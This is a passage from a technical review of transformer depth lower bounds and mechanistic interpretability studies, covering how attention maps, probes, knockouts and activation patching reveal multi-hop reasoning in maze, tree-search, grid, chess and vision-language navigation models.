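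Two layers are enough with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and precision that grows only with log n. In the first layer, each of Alice's tokens can copy the token before it, which Bob chose. Alice then can't compute her part of the second layer alone, so the argument fails for two layers.

### More heads in a single layer

This bound allows a one-layer model with few heads if its vectors are long enough or its numbers precise enough. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that, in a simpler kind of model, one attention layer with k heads cannot solve the (k + 1)-hop task at any vector length or precision. This simpler model has no MLP, and the score of each possible answer is a linear function of the attention output.

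The proof uses parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. Rajaraman and colleagues turn k + 1 bits into a (k + 1)-hop question whose answer is the parity of those bits. Each token in the question depends on at most one bit.

Each head then contributes a fraction to the difference between the scores of the two answers, and the fraction's numerator and denominator are sums of terms that each depend on at most one bit. Multiplying the difference by all k denominators gives a sum of products, each with k factors. Each product depends on at most k of the k + 1 bits, so flipping a bit it doesn't depend on changes the parity without changing the product.

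If we add up the products over all possible inputs, with a plus sign when the parity is even and a minus sign when it is odd, the terms cancel and the total is zero. A model that always gave the right parity would have a positive total, so no such model exists.

A single attention-only layer needs at least one head per hop. In the known constructions, the number of heads grows exponentially with the number of hops, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave open how many are necessary.

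### Could one layer solve the opposite-room task?

The following argument is based on SAT's architecture, not on an experiment. A one-layer SAT cannot look up R2 and then use its location to look up R7, and it cannot identify R7 from the picture alone. It would therefore have to collect the dances from all the rooms and then select the right one.

#### Without an MLP

Suppose first that SAT has no MLP, that its two heads share the same attention weights (as the formula in Cho and colleagues' appendix implies), and that its read-out is linear. Consider four episodes with the same question, a picture of the red dancer. R2 is opposite R7, and R4 is opposite R5. The red dancer is in R2 and the blue one in R4, or their positions are swapped. The dancer in R7 circles and the one in R5 jumps, or their movements are swapped. Everything else stays the same, including the order of the visits.

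| Red dancer's room | Dance in R7 | Dance in R5 | Right answer | Score for "circle" over "jump" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | circle | jump | circle | a₁ + b₁ |
| R2 | jump | circle | jump | a₁ + b₂ |
| R4 | circle | jump | jump | a₂ + b₁ |
| R4 | jump | circle | circle | a₂ + b₂ |

No frame depends on both the red dancer's room and the arrangement of the dances, so the score multiplied by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, is a sum of two parts, a and b. Part a depends only on which room the red dancer is in, and part b depends only on the dances in R7 and R5.

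The model needs positive scores in the first and last rows and negative scores in the middle two. But the scores in the first and last rows add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the scores in the middle two. The same total cannot be both positive and negative, so this model must get at least one episode wrong, no matter how long its vectors are or how precise its numbers are.

This is the parity argument with one head and two bits. It applies to eight rooms, not just to very large inputs, but it doesn't apply if the two heads have different weights or if an MLP follows the attention block, as in SAT.

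#### With an MLP

An MLP can combine a location and a set of dances in ways that a sum cannot, but only if the attention output still contains both. A plain average of the frames doesn't preserve which dance belonged to which room, though unequal weights could.

Suppose an agent visits four rooms once each and stores one token per room, which shows the whole dance. The place codes can raise or lower each room's score by a fixed amount, which could produce these weights:

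| Room | Dancer | Dance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | red | circle | 8/15 |
| East | blue | jump | 4/15 |
| South | green | jump | 2/15 |
| West | yellow | circle | 1/15 |

The code for "circle" then has a total weight of 9/15 in the attention output. The only way to make 9 from 8, 4, 2 and 1 is 8 + 1, so the circles were in the north and west. The red dancer's code has a weight of 8/15, which places the dancer in the north. The opposite room is the south, which had no circle, so the answer is "jump".

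The weights work like binary place values, so each extra room doubles the range they must cover. With eight rooms, they would run from 1/255 to 128/255, which an ordinary 32-bit number can represent.

Repeated visits make this harder, because a room's total weight also depends on how often the agent went there. With 40 visits, one safe method would give each room 41 times as much weight per visit as the room before it. The largest weight per visit would then be 41⁷, or about 2 × 10¹¹, times the smallest. Telling the totals apart would take at least 38 bits of precision, but a 32-bit floating-point number has about 24. A better method might need fewer bits.

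A real dance fills 32 frames, so the weights would also have to preserve the order of the movements, and the MLP would have to decode the result with 128 hidden units. Training seems unlikely to find such a solution. A two-layer SAT has a much easier one, because it can retrieve the dancer's location before searching for the dance.

#### What the size bound means for eight rooms

The argument with Alice and Bob also applies to this task. Alice chooses the dances in one room of each opposite pair, and Bob places the pictured dancer in one of the remaining rooms. If a one-layer SAT always answered correctly, Alice's message would let Bob name the dance in the opposite room.

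Suppose there are 16 types of dance, so each takes four bits to specify. Eight rooms form four pairs, so Alice's message needs at least 16 bits. If the two heads share their weights, the transformer's message consists of 128 numbers for the average value vector and one for the sum of the scores. At 32 bits each, that is 4,128 bits. The bound would rule out this model only if there were more than 1,032 pairs, or 2,064 rooms.

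A bound for large inputs therefore gives no reason to think that a one-layer SAT must fail with eight rooms, but it does explain why one layer becomes a worse choice as the number of rooms grows. The retraining experiment can test whether SAT needs a second layer in the published environment.

### How depth grows with the number of hops

For longer chains, a transformer can use pointer doubling to follow k hops with on the order of log k layers. Sanford and colleagues' proof that this many are also necessary depends on an unproven conjecture about parallel computing.

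The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture concerns many machines, each with much less memory than the input takes up. In each round, every machine computes something from its own memory and then exchanges messages with others. Their task is to decide whether N points form one cycle or two separate cycles of N/2 points. Every point has two neighbours in both cases, so a small part of the graph isn't enough to decide. The conjecture is that the number of rounds the machines need grows at least in proportion to log N.

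Sanford and colleagues prove that such machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers, if the number of heads times the vector length grows more slowly than the input. A transformer that solved long chains in too few layers would disprove the conjecture. Their lower bound, which assumes the conjecture, applies when k is even and grows as a power of the sequence length N, up to √N. If the number of heads times the vector length is at most of order k^(1−ε) for some constant ε between 0 and 1, the depth must grow at least in proportion to log k.

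Liu and colleagues point out that the simulation may use up to N² machines, so the link between the two kinds of computation is loose.

Other researchers have proved depth bounds without the conjecture, but for different tasks or more restricted models. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) gives the first unconditional bounds for decoder-only transformers with any fixed number of layers, on a task where the model applies a series of functions one after another. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) says that a comparable bound for plain k-hop reasoning appears to be open, and its own bound restricts the attention patterns. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, applies a bound by Yao and colleagues that assumes attention does not depend on the query. That bound would not cover SAT, whose attention has to depend on which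 dancer the query shows.

None of these results settles whether a two-hop question needs two layers, because a bound of order log k describes how depth grows as chains get longer but omits the constants that would matter when k is 2.

### How much of their depth language models use

Large language models have dozens of layers, so they could in principle follow long chains. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested whether they do, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. Layers in the second half of the model added much less to the residual stream, relative to its size, than layers in the first half.

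Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the layers after it, although it affected the prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. They conclude that the later layers mostly refine the current prediction independently of each other. Skipping these layers for earlier tokens also had very little effect on the computation at later tokens.

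To look for multi-step reasoning, researchers calculated the average position of the layers that mattered most to later computation. This average did not rise with the number of hops in a question or with the difficulty of a mathematics problem. If models worked through one hop per layer, they should have used deeper layers for questions with more hops.

The evidence against pointer doubling is weaker. Going from two hops to four would take only one more layer, and that difference could easily be hidden in an average over dozens of layers. Csordás and colleagues also describe their results for an individual two-hop question as less clear than those for arithmetic.

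*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters also under-use their depth, across different training methods and tasks. It also calls for more robust ways to measure effective depth.

*Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reduced the depth of a 32-layer model to 19 by running layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs instead of skipping layers. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose only to 9.1. Two layers that run in parallel cannot use each other's output, so most of these pairs did not need to run in sequence to predict ordinary text reasonably well. But an average over ordinary text could hide a large loss on the few questions that need one layer to use another's output.

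Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measure how similar a model's internal vectors are at different depths. For a model with L layers, they define

D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), summed over k from 1 to L − 1

where ρ(k) is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the vectors of layers that are k apart. D equals L if the layers have nothing in common and 1 if they are all the same.

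In models with at least seven billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, D was only between 1.15 and 2.30. Gahtan and colleagues warn against treating these low values as strong evidence of unused layers. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so its vectors resemble each other even when every layer adds something new. If all the additions were equally large and unrelated, D would be 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Fifteen of the 16 models they tested scored 20% to 44% below this value, mainly because their layers made related additions.

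For a four-layer model such as SAT, the formula gives 1.6 even if every layer contributes something entirely new. A low value of D would therefore not show that SAT needs only one or two layers.

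## What has been found inside models that navigate and plan

Several teams have examined transformers that solve mazes, move around grids or play chess. Many of these tasks need longer chains of look-ups than the opposite-room question, which needs two. In all of these models, tokens other than the query also exchange information with each other, so part of a chain can run through them without appearing in the query's row of an attention map.

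### An agent that prepares routes in its memories

Fang and Rajan trained their three-layer agent to predict the best next move in two kinds of environment. One is a five-by-five grid with a single reward. The other is a seven-level tree maze whose junctions split into two branches, with the reward at one of the dead ends. The training mazes lacked some branches, while the test maze was complete, with 64 dead ends. Each place has a code of ten random numbers that changes with every environment, so the agent can learn where things are only from its memories of a random exploration.

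After finding the reward once in a new grid, the agent performed close to its best. When its memories contained only a roundabout route to the reward, it took the shortest path in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

#### What the query needed

Fang and Rajan tested whether an agent plans its route at the moment of choosing, in which case it should retrieve memories of the places along the way. They used integrated gradients, which scores each input by adding up gradients as the input changes from a baseline to its real value. Averaged over 50 environments, scores were high for memories of places near the agent and near the reward, but close to zero for those in between. A six-layer version of the model gave a similar pattern.

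They also used attention knockout. For each place on the route, they blocked the query's attention to every memory involving that place, one layer at a time. Blocking places in the middle of the route did not make the agent's choices worse in either environment. They conclude that the agent does not plan a path when it has to act.

In the grid, it appears to use direction instead. Probes, simple functions trained to read a quantity from a token's vector, could recover the agent's position to within about one square by layer 2, as well as the angle from the agent to the reward. Knockouts hurt performance only in layer 2, and only when they removed memories near the agent or the reward. Using the angle to head straight for the reward would explain the shortcuts.

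A further result suggests that the query can make this comparison itself. Memories can attend only to earlier memories, so a memory recorded before the agent found the reward cannot contain the direction to it. But the agent did equally well when it started from places it had seen only before finding the reward.

#### Why the query's map would mislead in the tree maze

The tree maze has 127 places, and going down a branch is the best move at only six of them, the junctions on the route from the root to the reward. The agent has a strong tendency to go up, so it mainly has to recognise when it is at one of those six.

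Fang and Rajan restricted the query's attention in the last layer to memories involving the agent's current location, and this did not affect the agent's choices. Narrowing these memories to steps on the route to the reward also had no effect, whether the step led towards the reward or away from it. Performance fell when the query could attend only to steps off the route.

A raw memory of a step between two junctions does not show whether a reward lies several junctions further on. But probes could decode from a memory token whether its step was on the route, and which action would reverse the step. Fang and Rajan therefore suggest that the earlier layers link memories together, starting from the reward, and that the query then reads the result from a memory of the agent's current location.

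Suppose an agent walks from the root A to B, C and then D, where it finds the reward, and then walks back. This invented example shows how the memories of the return trip could pass the information along:

| Layer | Token | Attends to | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step from C to B | Step from C to D, with the reward | This step is on the route |
| 2 | Step from B to A | Step from C to B | This step is on the route |
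| 3 | Query at A | Step from B to A | Reverse this step to reach the reward |

In layer 3, the query's row shows attention only to a memory of the step between A and B. The rest of the chain is in the memory tokens' rows in layers 1 and 2, and the token labelled "step from B to A" now contains more than that step. Someone who looked only at the query's row in layer 3 might wrongly conclude that the agent made one look-up and recalled nothing beyond the next junction.

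The real route has six moves, but memories can exchange information that affects the query in only two layers, so passing it along one step per layer would be too slow. The model might instead join longer pieces of the route, as in pointer doubling, or match places several moves apart, since nearby places have similar codes. Fang and Rajan do not determine which happens.

#### What the tests leave open

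The attribution scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's average gradient by the difference between the input's real and baseline values. Fang and Rajan's baseline removed the actions from the memories but left the places and rewards unchanged, so under the standard formula the places and rewards score exactly zero however the model uses them. A low score in the middle of the route shows that the actions recorded there mattered little, but the places could still have linked one memory to the next.

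The knockouts have a similar limit, because they blocked only the query's attention links. They show that the query does not need direct access to memories from the middle of the route, which is what Fang and Rajan claim, but the agent's answer may still depend on those memories indirectly. The evidence that memories become linked to one another comes from the probes and from attention maps, in which memories attended to nearby places more in layer 1 than in layer 2. A more direct test would block attention between memories along the route and check whether the agent still turns the right way at the junctions.

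### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

In another tree task, much of the chain does appear in the row of the token that gives the answer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, 2024) trained a six-layer model with one head per layer to find paths in trees of 16 numbered nodes. The input lists the tree's connections, or edges, then a goal and the root. The model writes the path from the root to the goal one node at a time, and it got the entire path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

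Going down a tree means choosing between branches, while going up never does, because every node has only one parent. The model uses this by starting at the goal and working upwards. Suppose the tree contains the edges 1→4, 4→7 and 7→9, the root is 1 and the goal is 9. The last token, which predicts the next node, works as follows:

| Layer | Last token attends to | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
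| 1 | The goal | The goal is 9 |
| 2 | The edge that ends in 9 | 7 leads to 9 |
| 3 | The edge that ends in 7 | 4 leads to 7 |
| 4 | The edge that ends in 4 | 1 leads to 4, so the next node is 4 |

For this to work, the token for the end of each edge must also contain the start of that edge, which the layer 1 head copies there. After layer 1, probes could recover the complete edge from the end token with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before that layer.

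Each look-up in the table is an example of query-composition because it uses the node that the previous look-up found. Brinkmann and colleagues call the layer 2 step key-composition, but in their formula the output of layer 1 enters through the query. Nearly all the attention weight in each layer goes to one token, so the last token's row of the attention map shows the climb in order.

#### Swapping outputs between trees

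The researchers checked this reading with causal scrubbing, which replaces an internal vector with one from another input that should mean the same thing. If the head in layer 3 finds the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. They swapped the outputs of heads between such trees and calculated

score = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (normal loss − random loss)

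where the random loss is that of a model that gives every answer the same score. A result of 1 means that the swap did no damage. The score was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges, the furthest that layers 2 to 6 can climb at one edge each.

This test is more specific than a knockout, which blocks a link and shows only that the model relies on something the link carried. If swapping the head's output between trees that share the node in question but differ in other ways does not hurt performance, this shows that the output carries that node and little else that the model uses.

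#### Paths that are too long for one chain

On longer paths, the model also computes parts of the path at other tokens, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These are commas, or tokens whose information the model has already copied elsewhere, so they can store intermediate results. At each register token, the model picks a node and works upward from it. At the last token in the sequence, it can then join the resulting piece of path to the piece it has built there.

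Probes recovered these pieces from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the model used them, the researchers replaced the register tokens' vectors with vectors from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a substantial effect beyond that. An attention map of the last token alone would therefore leave out part of the search for long paths.

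The heads in the last two layers also change roles. On paths of more than five edges, swapping their outputs on the assumption that they were still climbing the tree made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. The heads instead contribute to a cruder method, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

In this method, the model attends to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge that receives attention raises the score of its start and lowers the score of its end. Suppose the current node leads to X and Y, X leads to Z, and Y and Z are dead ends. Only the edge from X to Z receives attention, so if each change is 1 point, X scores 1, Y scores 0 and Z scores −1, and the model chooses X. The edges to X and Y would be dark on the attention map, although X and Y are the only possible next nodes. Saparov and colleagues found similar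 cases in their search models, where the token that supplied the information was the only one without attention.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on edges in random order but examined it only on edge lists ordered from the leaves to the root. With other orders, the model seemed to use similar mechanisms but different register tokens.

Their results also don't show that the task itself needs one layer per edge. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task in one-layer transformers that write out their steps, and examines whether longer written reasoning can replace depth.

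### From recorded moves to a map of the grid

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on text that describes walks around a four-by-four grid. Each place has a random two-letter name, so a walk might begin "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The Foraging model learned to continue random walks. Two other models learned to write the shortest path between two places after reading a walk.

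The researchers tested the Foraging model on loops, where the walk returns to its starting place and the model has to name that place. After "ab EAST cd WEST", the answer is "ab". The answer is also "ab" after "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh NORTH", but the model has to combine four moves to find it.

In layer 1, several heads attended from the last direction to the second most recent place. Copying that place gives the right answer in the two-move loop ("ab") but the wrong one in the four-move loop ("ef"). From an attention map of layer 1, the model would therefore appear to use a method that solves only the shortest loops.

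Baumgartner and colleagues then set the vectors of all past direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer at a time. On two-move loops, accuracy was 65% when they did this at layer 1 and 100% at layer 2. On loops of four to twelve moves, accuracy was near zero in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards. By layer 8, the model had apparently transferred what it needed from the directions to other tokens. This is consistent with the probe results, in which probes recovered the coordinates of places about as well at layer 8 as at any later layer (R² of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect).

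Zeros are unnatural inputs, and they might do less damage late in a network because fewer layers remain. The shortest-path models have the same architecture, but their accuracy recovered only gradually and continued to depend on the directions through all 12 layers. The sudden recovery in the Foraging model is therefore unlikely to come from the number of remaining layers alone, though the comparison isn't exact because the tasks differ.

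Models sometimes improved without a new mechanism. One shortest-path model, trained only on walks that visit every place once, was perfect on that task but solved only 3.6% of problems that required crossing a five-by-five grid from one edge to the other. After further training on random walks, it solved 78% of them but depended on the direction tokens in the same way.

The Foraging model's method also seems to depend on how much of the walk it has read. After two or three moves, it mostly reversed the last move, and its predicted next steps were always valid. Its accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 moves and rose above 96% after 30. An attention map of a short walk might therefore show a different method from the one the model uses later. Baumgartner and colleagues have not worked out how the layers between the first and the eighth build the spatial map.

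### How maze solvers store connections

Two related studies examined models that read a maze as text. The input lists pairs of connected cells in random order, then a start and a target, and the model writes the path.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, found what they call an adjacency head in a small six-layer model. Over 200 mazes, this head attended mostly to cells one step away from the current position. They identified it by measuring how much each head's output directly contributed to predicting the correct next cell.

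The head's map looks like an agent following the corridors. Attending to neighbouring cells may explain how the model continues along a corridor, but not how it chooses which way to go. The model learned from mazes without forks, where the first step determines the rest of the path. On six-by-six mazes of this type, it predicted later steps correctly 97.3% of the time but the first step only 71.5%. Only 54.3% of its complete paths avoided crossing walls.

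Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not use interventions to test whether the model needs the head, leaving that for later work. They also trained probes on a larger, 12-layer model. The probes could reconstruct most of the maze's walls by layer 2 from a single token, the marker that opens the path. However, a probe can recover information that the model never uses, and later researchers reported difficulty changing a model's behaviour through features that probes had found.

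#### Changing the maze inside the model

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) made such changes successfully in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two six-layer models, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Each connection in the input consists of four tokens: a cell, an arrow, another cell and a semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's made semicolons attend one or three tokens back, to the two cells. The semicolon therefore stored the connection, much as edge tokens did in the tree model.

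After the hundredth token, Stan's heads shifted to attending five and seven tokens back, to the cells of the connection before the most recent one. A reader who assumed that each semicolon stores the connection just before it would mislabel the attention map from that point on.

To check what the models stored at the semicolons, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In Terry, almost every possible connection had its own feature, while Stan used a connection-specific feature together with a general one. The researchers then replaced each head's output at a semicolon with its average over mazes that lacked the connection. This weakened the features for the connections that the head appeared to handle, judging by its attention.

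Finally, they switched individual features on or off in 200 mazes per connection. When they switched on the feature for a missing connection, the model could draw a path through the wall as though the connection existed. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In Stan, adding them worked 35% of the time. Removing them never worked, because the test mazes had longer inputs than Stan could handle even before the change.

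These experiments confirm what the first-layer maps suggested about storage. They provide much less evidence about the search that follows, because a model could use the stored connections to find the target in several ways.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program to find out whether it still looks ahead to future moves. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer, and one token for each square. Every square can attend to every other, and the score of a move depends on the final vectors of the squares where it starts and ends.

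In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4. The knight move is good only because of the rook move, the third in the sequence. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should reach g6.

Jenner and colleagues tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They used activation patching, replacing one square's vector with the vector for the same square on a slightly altered board. They measured the effect as the change in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination,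 had an average effect of only 0.55.

#### One attention weight out of 1.5 million

The researchers next patched each of the 360 heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect, so they looked at its attention map. The head often gave a large weight from the first move's destination (g6 in the example) to the third move's destination (h4). In 29.8% of puzzles, this was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights.

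They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. They had identified the head by patching, formed a hypothesis about its role from the attention map, and tested that hypothesis with a knockout.

Another 78 heads have attention maps that resemble the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks. To test whether these heads help compute the consequences of the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving that move's destination square through the heads for the relevant piece. In the example, these are the rook heads and the square is h4. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

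Each knockout measured only the effect on the chosen move. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether what head 12 carries depends on the rook heads, so these findings do not establish that the rook heads detect the checkmate and head 12 then carries that information back to g6. Jenner and colleagues also say that they have no precise description of the algorithm.

#### When the pattern holds

The selection of puzzles also affects how far the result generalises. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply ends on the same square as the first move, as when a pawn captures the knight that just moved to g6, compared with 47% before the researchers selected the hard puzzles.

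*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorts puzzles by which moves end on the same square. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the first two moves ended on the same square and the third on another, with an average effect on the log odds of up to 0.73. When all three moves ended on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. The head's attention map therefore describes how the network handles some puzzles, and the network must distribute the computation differently in others. Cruz also found that the same head helps with the fifth and seventh moves in certain longer puzzles.

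A network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions the network appears to forget, to test whether look-ahead fails or a later step overrides it. The paper argues that learned priors override it. If so, an attention map could show a real chain of look-ups even though something else determined the answer.

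### Where the steps took place

The studies differ in where they located the steps and in how well an attention map alone would have identified them.

| Study | Where the steps took place | What the map suggested | Most informative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and Rajan, tree maze | Probably among the memories, with a last look-up by the query | The query recalls only its present place | Restricting the query's last look-up |
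| Brinkmann and colleagues, short paths | At the last token | A climb from the goal, which was right | Swapping head outputs between trees |
| Brinkmann and colleagues, long paths | At the last token and the register tokens | Only part of the search, if the map omits the register tokens | Patching the register tokens |
| Baumgartner and colleagues, Foraging model | Across the first eight layers, in an unknown way | Reversing the last move, which solves only the shortest loops | Removing the directions at each layer |
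| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Only a step to neighbouring cells is known | Following corridors | None on the head itself |
| Spies and colleagues | At the semicolons, for storage only | Joining the two cells of a connection, which was right | Switching features on and off |
| Jenner and colleagues | Between the squares of future moves | A link from the third move to the first, which was right for some puzzles | Removing one attention weight |

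The order of the input explains some of these differences. In the models that process tokens in order, a token can use only what comes before it. The tree maze agent finds the reward during exploration, so the model can compute at later memories which steps lead there, before any query arrives. In the task of Brinkmann and colleagues, the goal comes after the edges, so the edge tokens have no information about which goal to search from. The search from the goal therefore has to take place at the end of the input, where it appears in the last token's row of the attention map. The register tokens start climbing the tree before the model has processed the goal, so some of the paths they store turn out to be useless.

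A reader can therefore estimate how much a query's attention row leaves out by considering what the other tokens could have computed without the query. In the opposite-room experiment, they could have computed nothing, because SAT's memories never exchange information.

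## Attention maps in large language, vision and robot models

Most of the navigation models in the previous section were small and learned a single task. Large pretrained models are harder to interpret because they have dozens of layers and hundreds or thousands of heads, and their tokens exchange information in nearly every layer. Their weights also store facts that appear nowhere in the input, so a step in their reasoning may not involve retrieving anything from another token.

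### Spatial puzzles in a language model

In *From Building Blocks to Planning*, Tahmasbi, Majidi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model, on puzzles drawn in text characters. Each puzzle shows two shapes, and the model has to turn one into the other by rotating, moving or resizing it, one action at a time. The researchers first trained the model on 12,000 single-action examples. They then froze it, added small adapter layers, and trained these with rewards on puzzles that need up to five actions.

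The table shows the average reward on 100 new puzzles, out of a maximum of 2.7.

| Training | Picture updated after each action | Picture never updated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| Single actions only | −0.068 | −0.120 |
| Rewards only | 1.626 | −0.216 |
| Single actions, then rewards | 2.457 | 1.717 |

The task in the last column is closer to multi-step reasoning, because the picture never changes and the model has to work out the current state from the original picture and a list of its past actions. The fully trained model usually started well and then lost track of the state.

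Tahmasbi and colleagues compared attention in the original model with attention in the one trained on single actions. The two differed most in layers 16 and 20 and much less in the first and last layers. In the middle layers, the trained model attended more to the characters that draw the shapes. In most layers, it attended more to the written instructions than to the picture, and the instructions' greater length doesn't fully explain the difference.

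This evidence is correlational and doesn't include the model that solved the puzzles. Training on single actions alone slightly lowered the reward on longer puzzles, so the changes in attention did not by themselves make the model better at planning. They may have helped later, since the adapters were built on the model trained on single actions, but the comparison doesn't test that.

The measure is also rough, because it averages raw query–key products over heads before any softmax, which can cancel out differences between the heads. A better test would change one past action in the list and use activation patching to find the layer where the next action starts to depend on it.

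### Changing a model's attention to an image

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens and processes them together with the words of a question. In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied one such model, LLaVA-1.5, on questions such as where a beer bottle is in relation to an armchair. Image tokens made up about 90% of the input but received only about 10% of the attention from the first token of the answer.

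The researchers used an object detector to mark the objects named in each question and measured how closely the model's attention matched their positions. On a set of simple photographs called Controlled A, this overlap predicted whether the answer was right. In layer 17, a randomly chosen correct answer had more overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one 95% of the time. The figure was 52% in the first layer, close to chance, and 77% in the last.

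This correlation may partly reflect differences between the questions. Controlled A shows the same two objects in four arrangements: left, right, on and under. LLaVA-1.5 answered 60.3% of the individual questions correctly, but it never got all four arrangements right for any pair, and it did better on left and right than on the other two. A cup on a table and a cup beside a table also fill different parts of the picture, so the overlap could differ between arrangements for reasons unrelated to how the model finds its answer.

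Chen and colleagues also gathered causal evidence by changing the attention scores directly. Raising the scores of all image tokens by the same amount lowered accuracy by up to 3.6 percentage points on Controlled A. They then multiplied the image scores by a factor α in every head and layer. Values above 1 concentrate attention on the image tokens that already score highest, and values below 1 spread it out. Their method, AdaptVis, uses a high α when the model's confidence in its answer is high and a low α otherwise.

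| Images | LLaVA-1.5 | With AdaptVis | LLaVA-1.6 | With AdaptVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled A | 60.3% | 84.9% | 48.2% | 98.2% |
| Controlled B | 73.1% | 83.8% | 63.0% | 73.4% |
| COCO, one object | 53.0% | 53.6% | 59.7% | 63.1% |
| COCO, two objects | 58.2% | 59.9% | 41.8% | 47.7% |
| Visual Genome, one object | 35.9% | 42.7% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Visual Genome, two objects | 40.8% | 48.1% | 7.3% | 17.2% |

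The 50-point gain on Controlled A is unusually large. On the more cluttered photographs of COCO and Visual Genome, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 9.9 points. The researchers tuned the settings for each image set on a small sample from that set.

Models did not always answer better when their attention was more focused. When Chen and colleagues used the same α for every image in a set, concentrating attention worked best on the cluttered photographs, but on the simple ones, spreading it out worked best in three of four cases. They suggest that a model attending to the wrong place benefits from considering more of the image.

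Multiplying the scores can also change how much attention the image receives in total. If two image tokens score −4 and −2 and a text token scores 0, the image receives 13% of the weight. Multiplying the image scores by α = 0.5 changes them to −2 and −1 and raises the image's share to 33%. Some of the effect might therefore come from the changed balance between image and text, although raising the image's share alone didn't help.

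The experiment shows that attention to the image affects the answer. It provides no evidence of a chain of look-ups, because the researchers changed every layer at once.

#### Spatial information outside the objects' patches

An attention map over the image can miss spatial information that the model has already moved to the text tokens. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that vision language models attach an object's location to the word that names it. The answer token could then get a bottle's location from the word "bottle" without attending to the bottle in the image.

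Averaging attention over heads can also hide the relevant ones. *Attention in Space* (2026) found that only a few heads specialise in spatial tasks, across several model families. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy and strengthening them raised it, which is causal evidence that they matter.

Errors may also come from the vectors that a head uses to compute its scores. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that the vectors of image tokens can be so long that they obscure information about position, and reports better spatial reasoning after normalising their lengths. An attention map would show the resulting weights but not the vector lengths that led to them.

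Attending to the right place may not be enough for a model to answer correctly. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues, who found that vision-language models can register the relevant visual evidence without fully using it in their answers.

### A navigation model whose attention narrows with depth

The closest published case to the opposite-room map comes from DualVLN, a system that guides robots through buildings (Wei, Wan et al., 2025, *Ground Slow, Move Fast*). It combines a large vision-language model with a small, fast controller. The large model reads an instruction and a series of camera images, then writes the coordinates of a point in the current image for the robot to head towards. The controller turns that point into a path. On a standard benchmark, DualVLN reached the goal in 64.3% of episodes in simulated buildings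 that were not in its training data.

Wei and colleagues plotted the large model's attention as it chose a point. In the shallower layers, attention covered objects, the layout of the scene and words about direction. In deeper layers, it concentrated increasingly around the chosen point. They describe this as gradual refinement from a broad understanding of the scene to a precise location.

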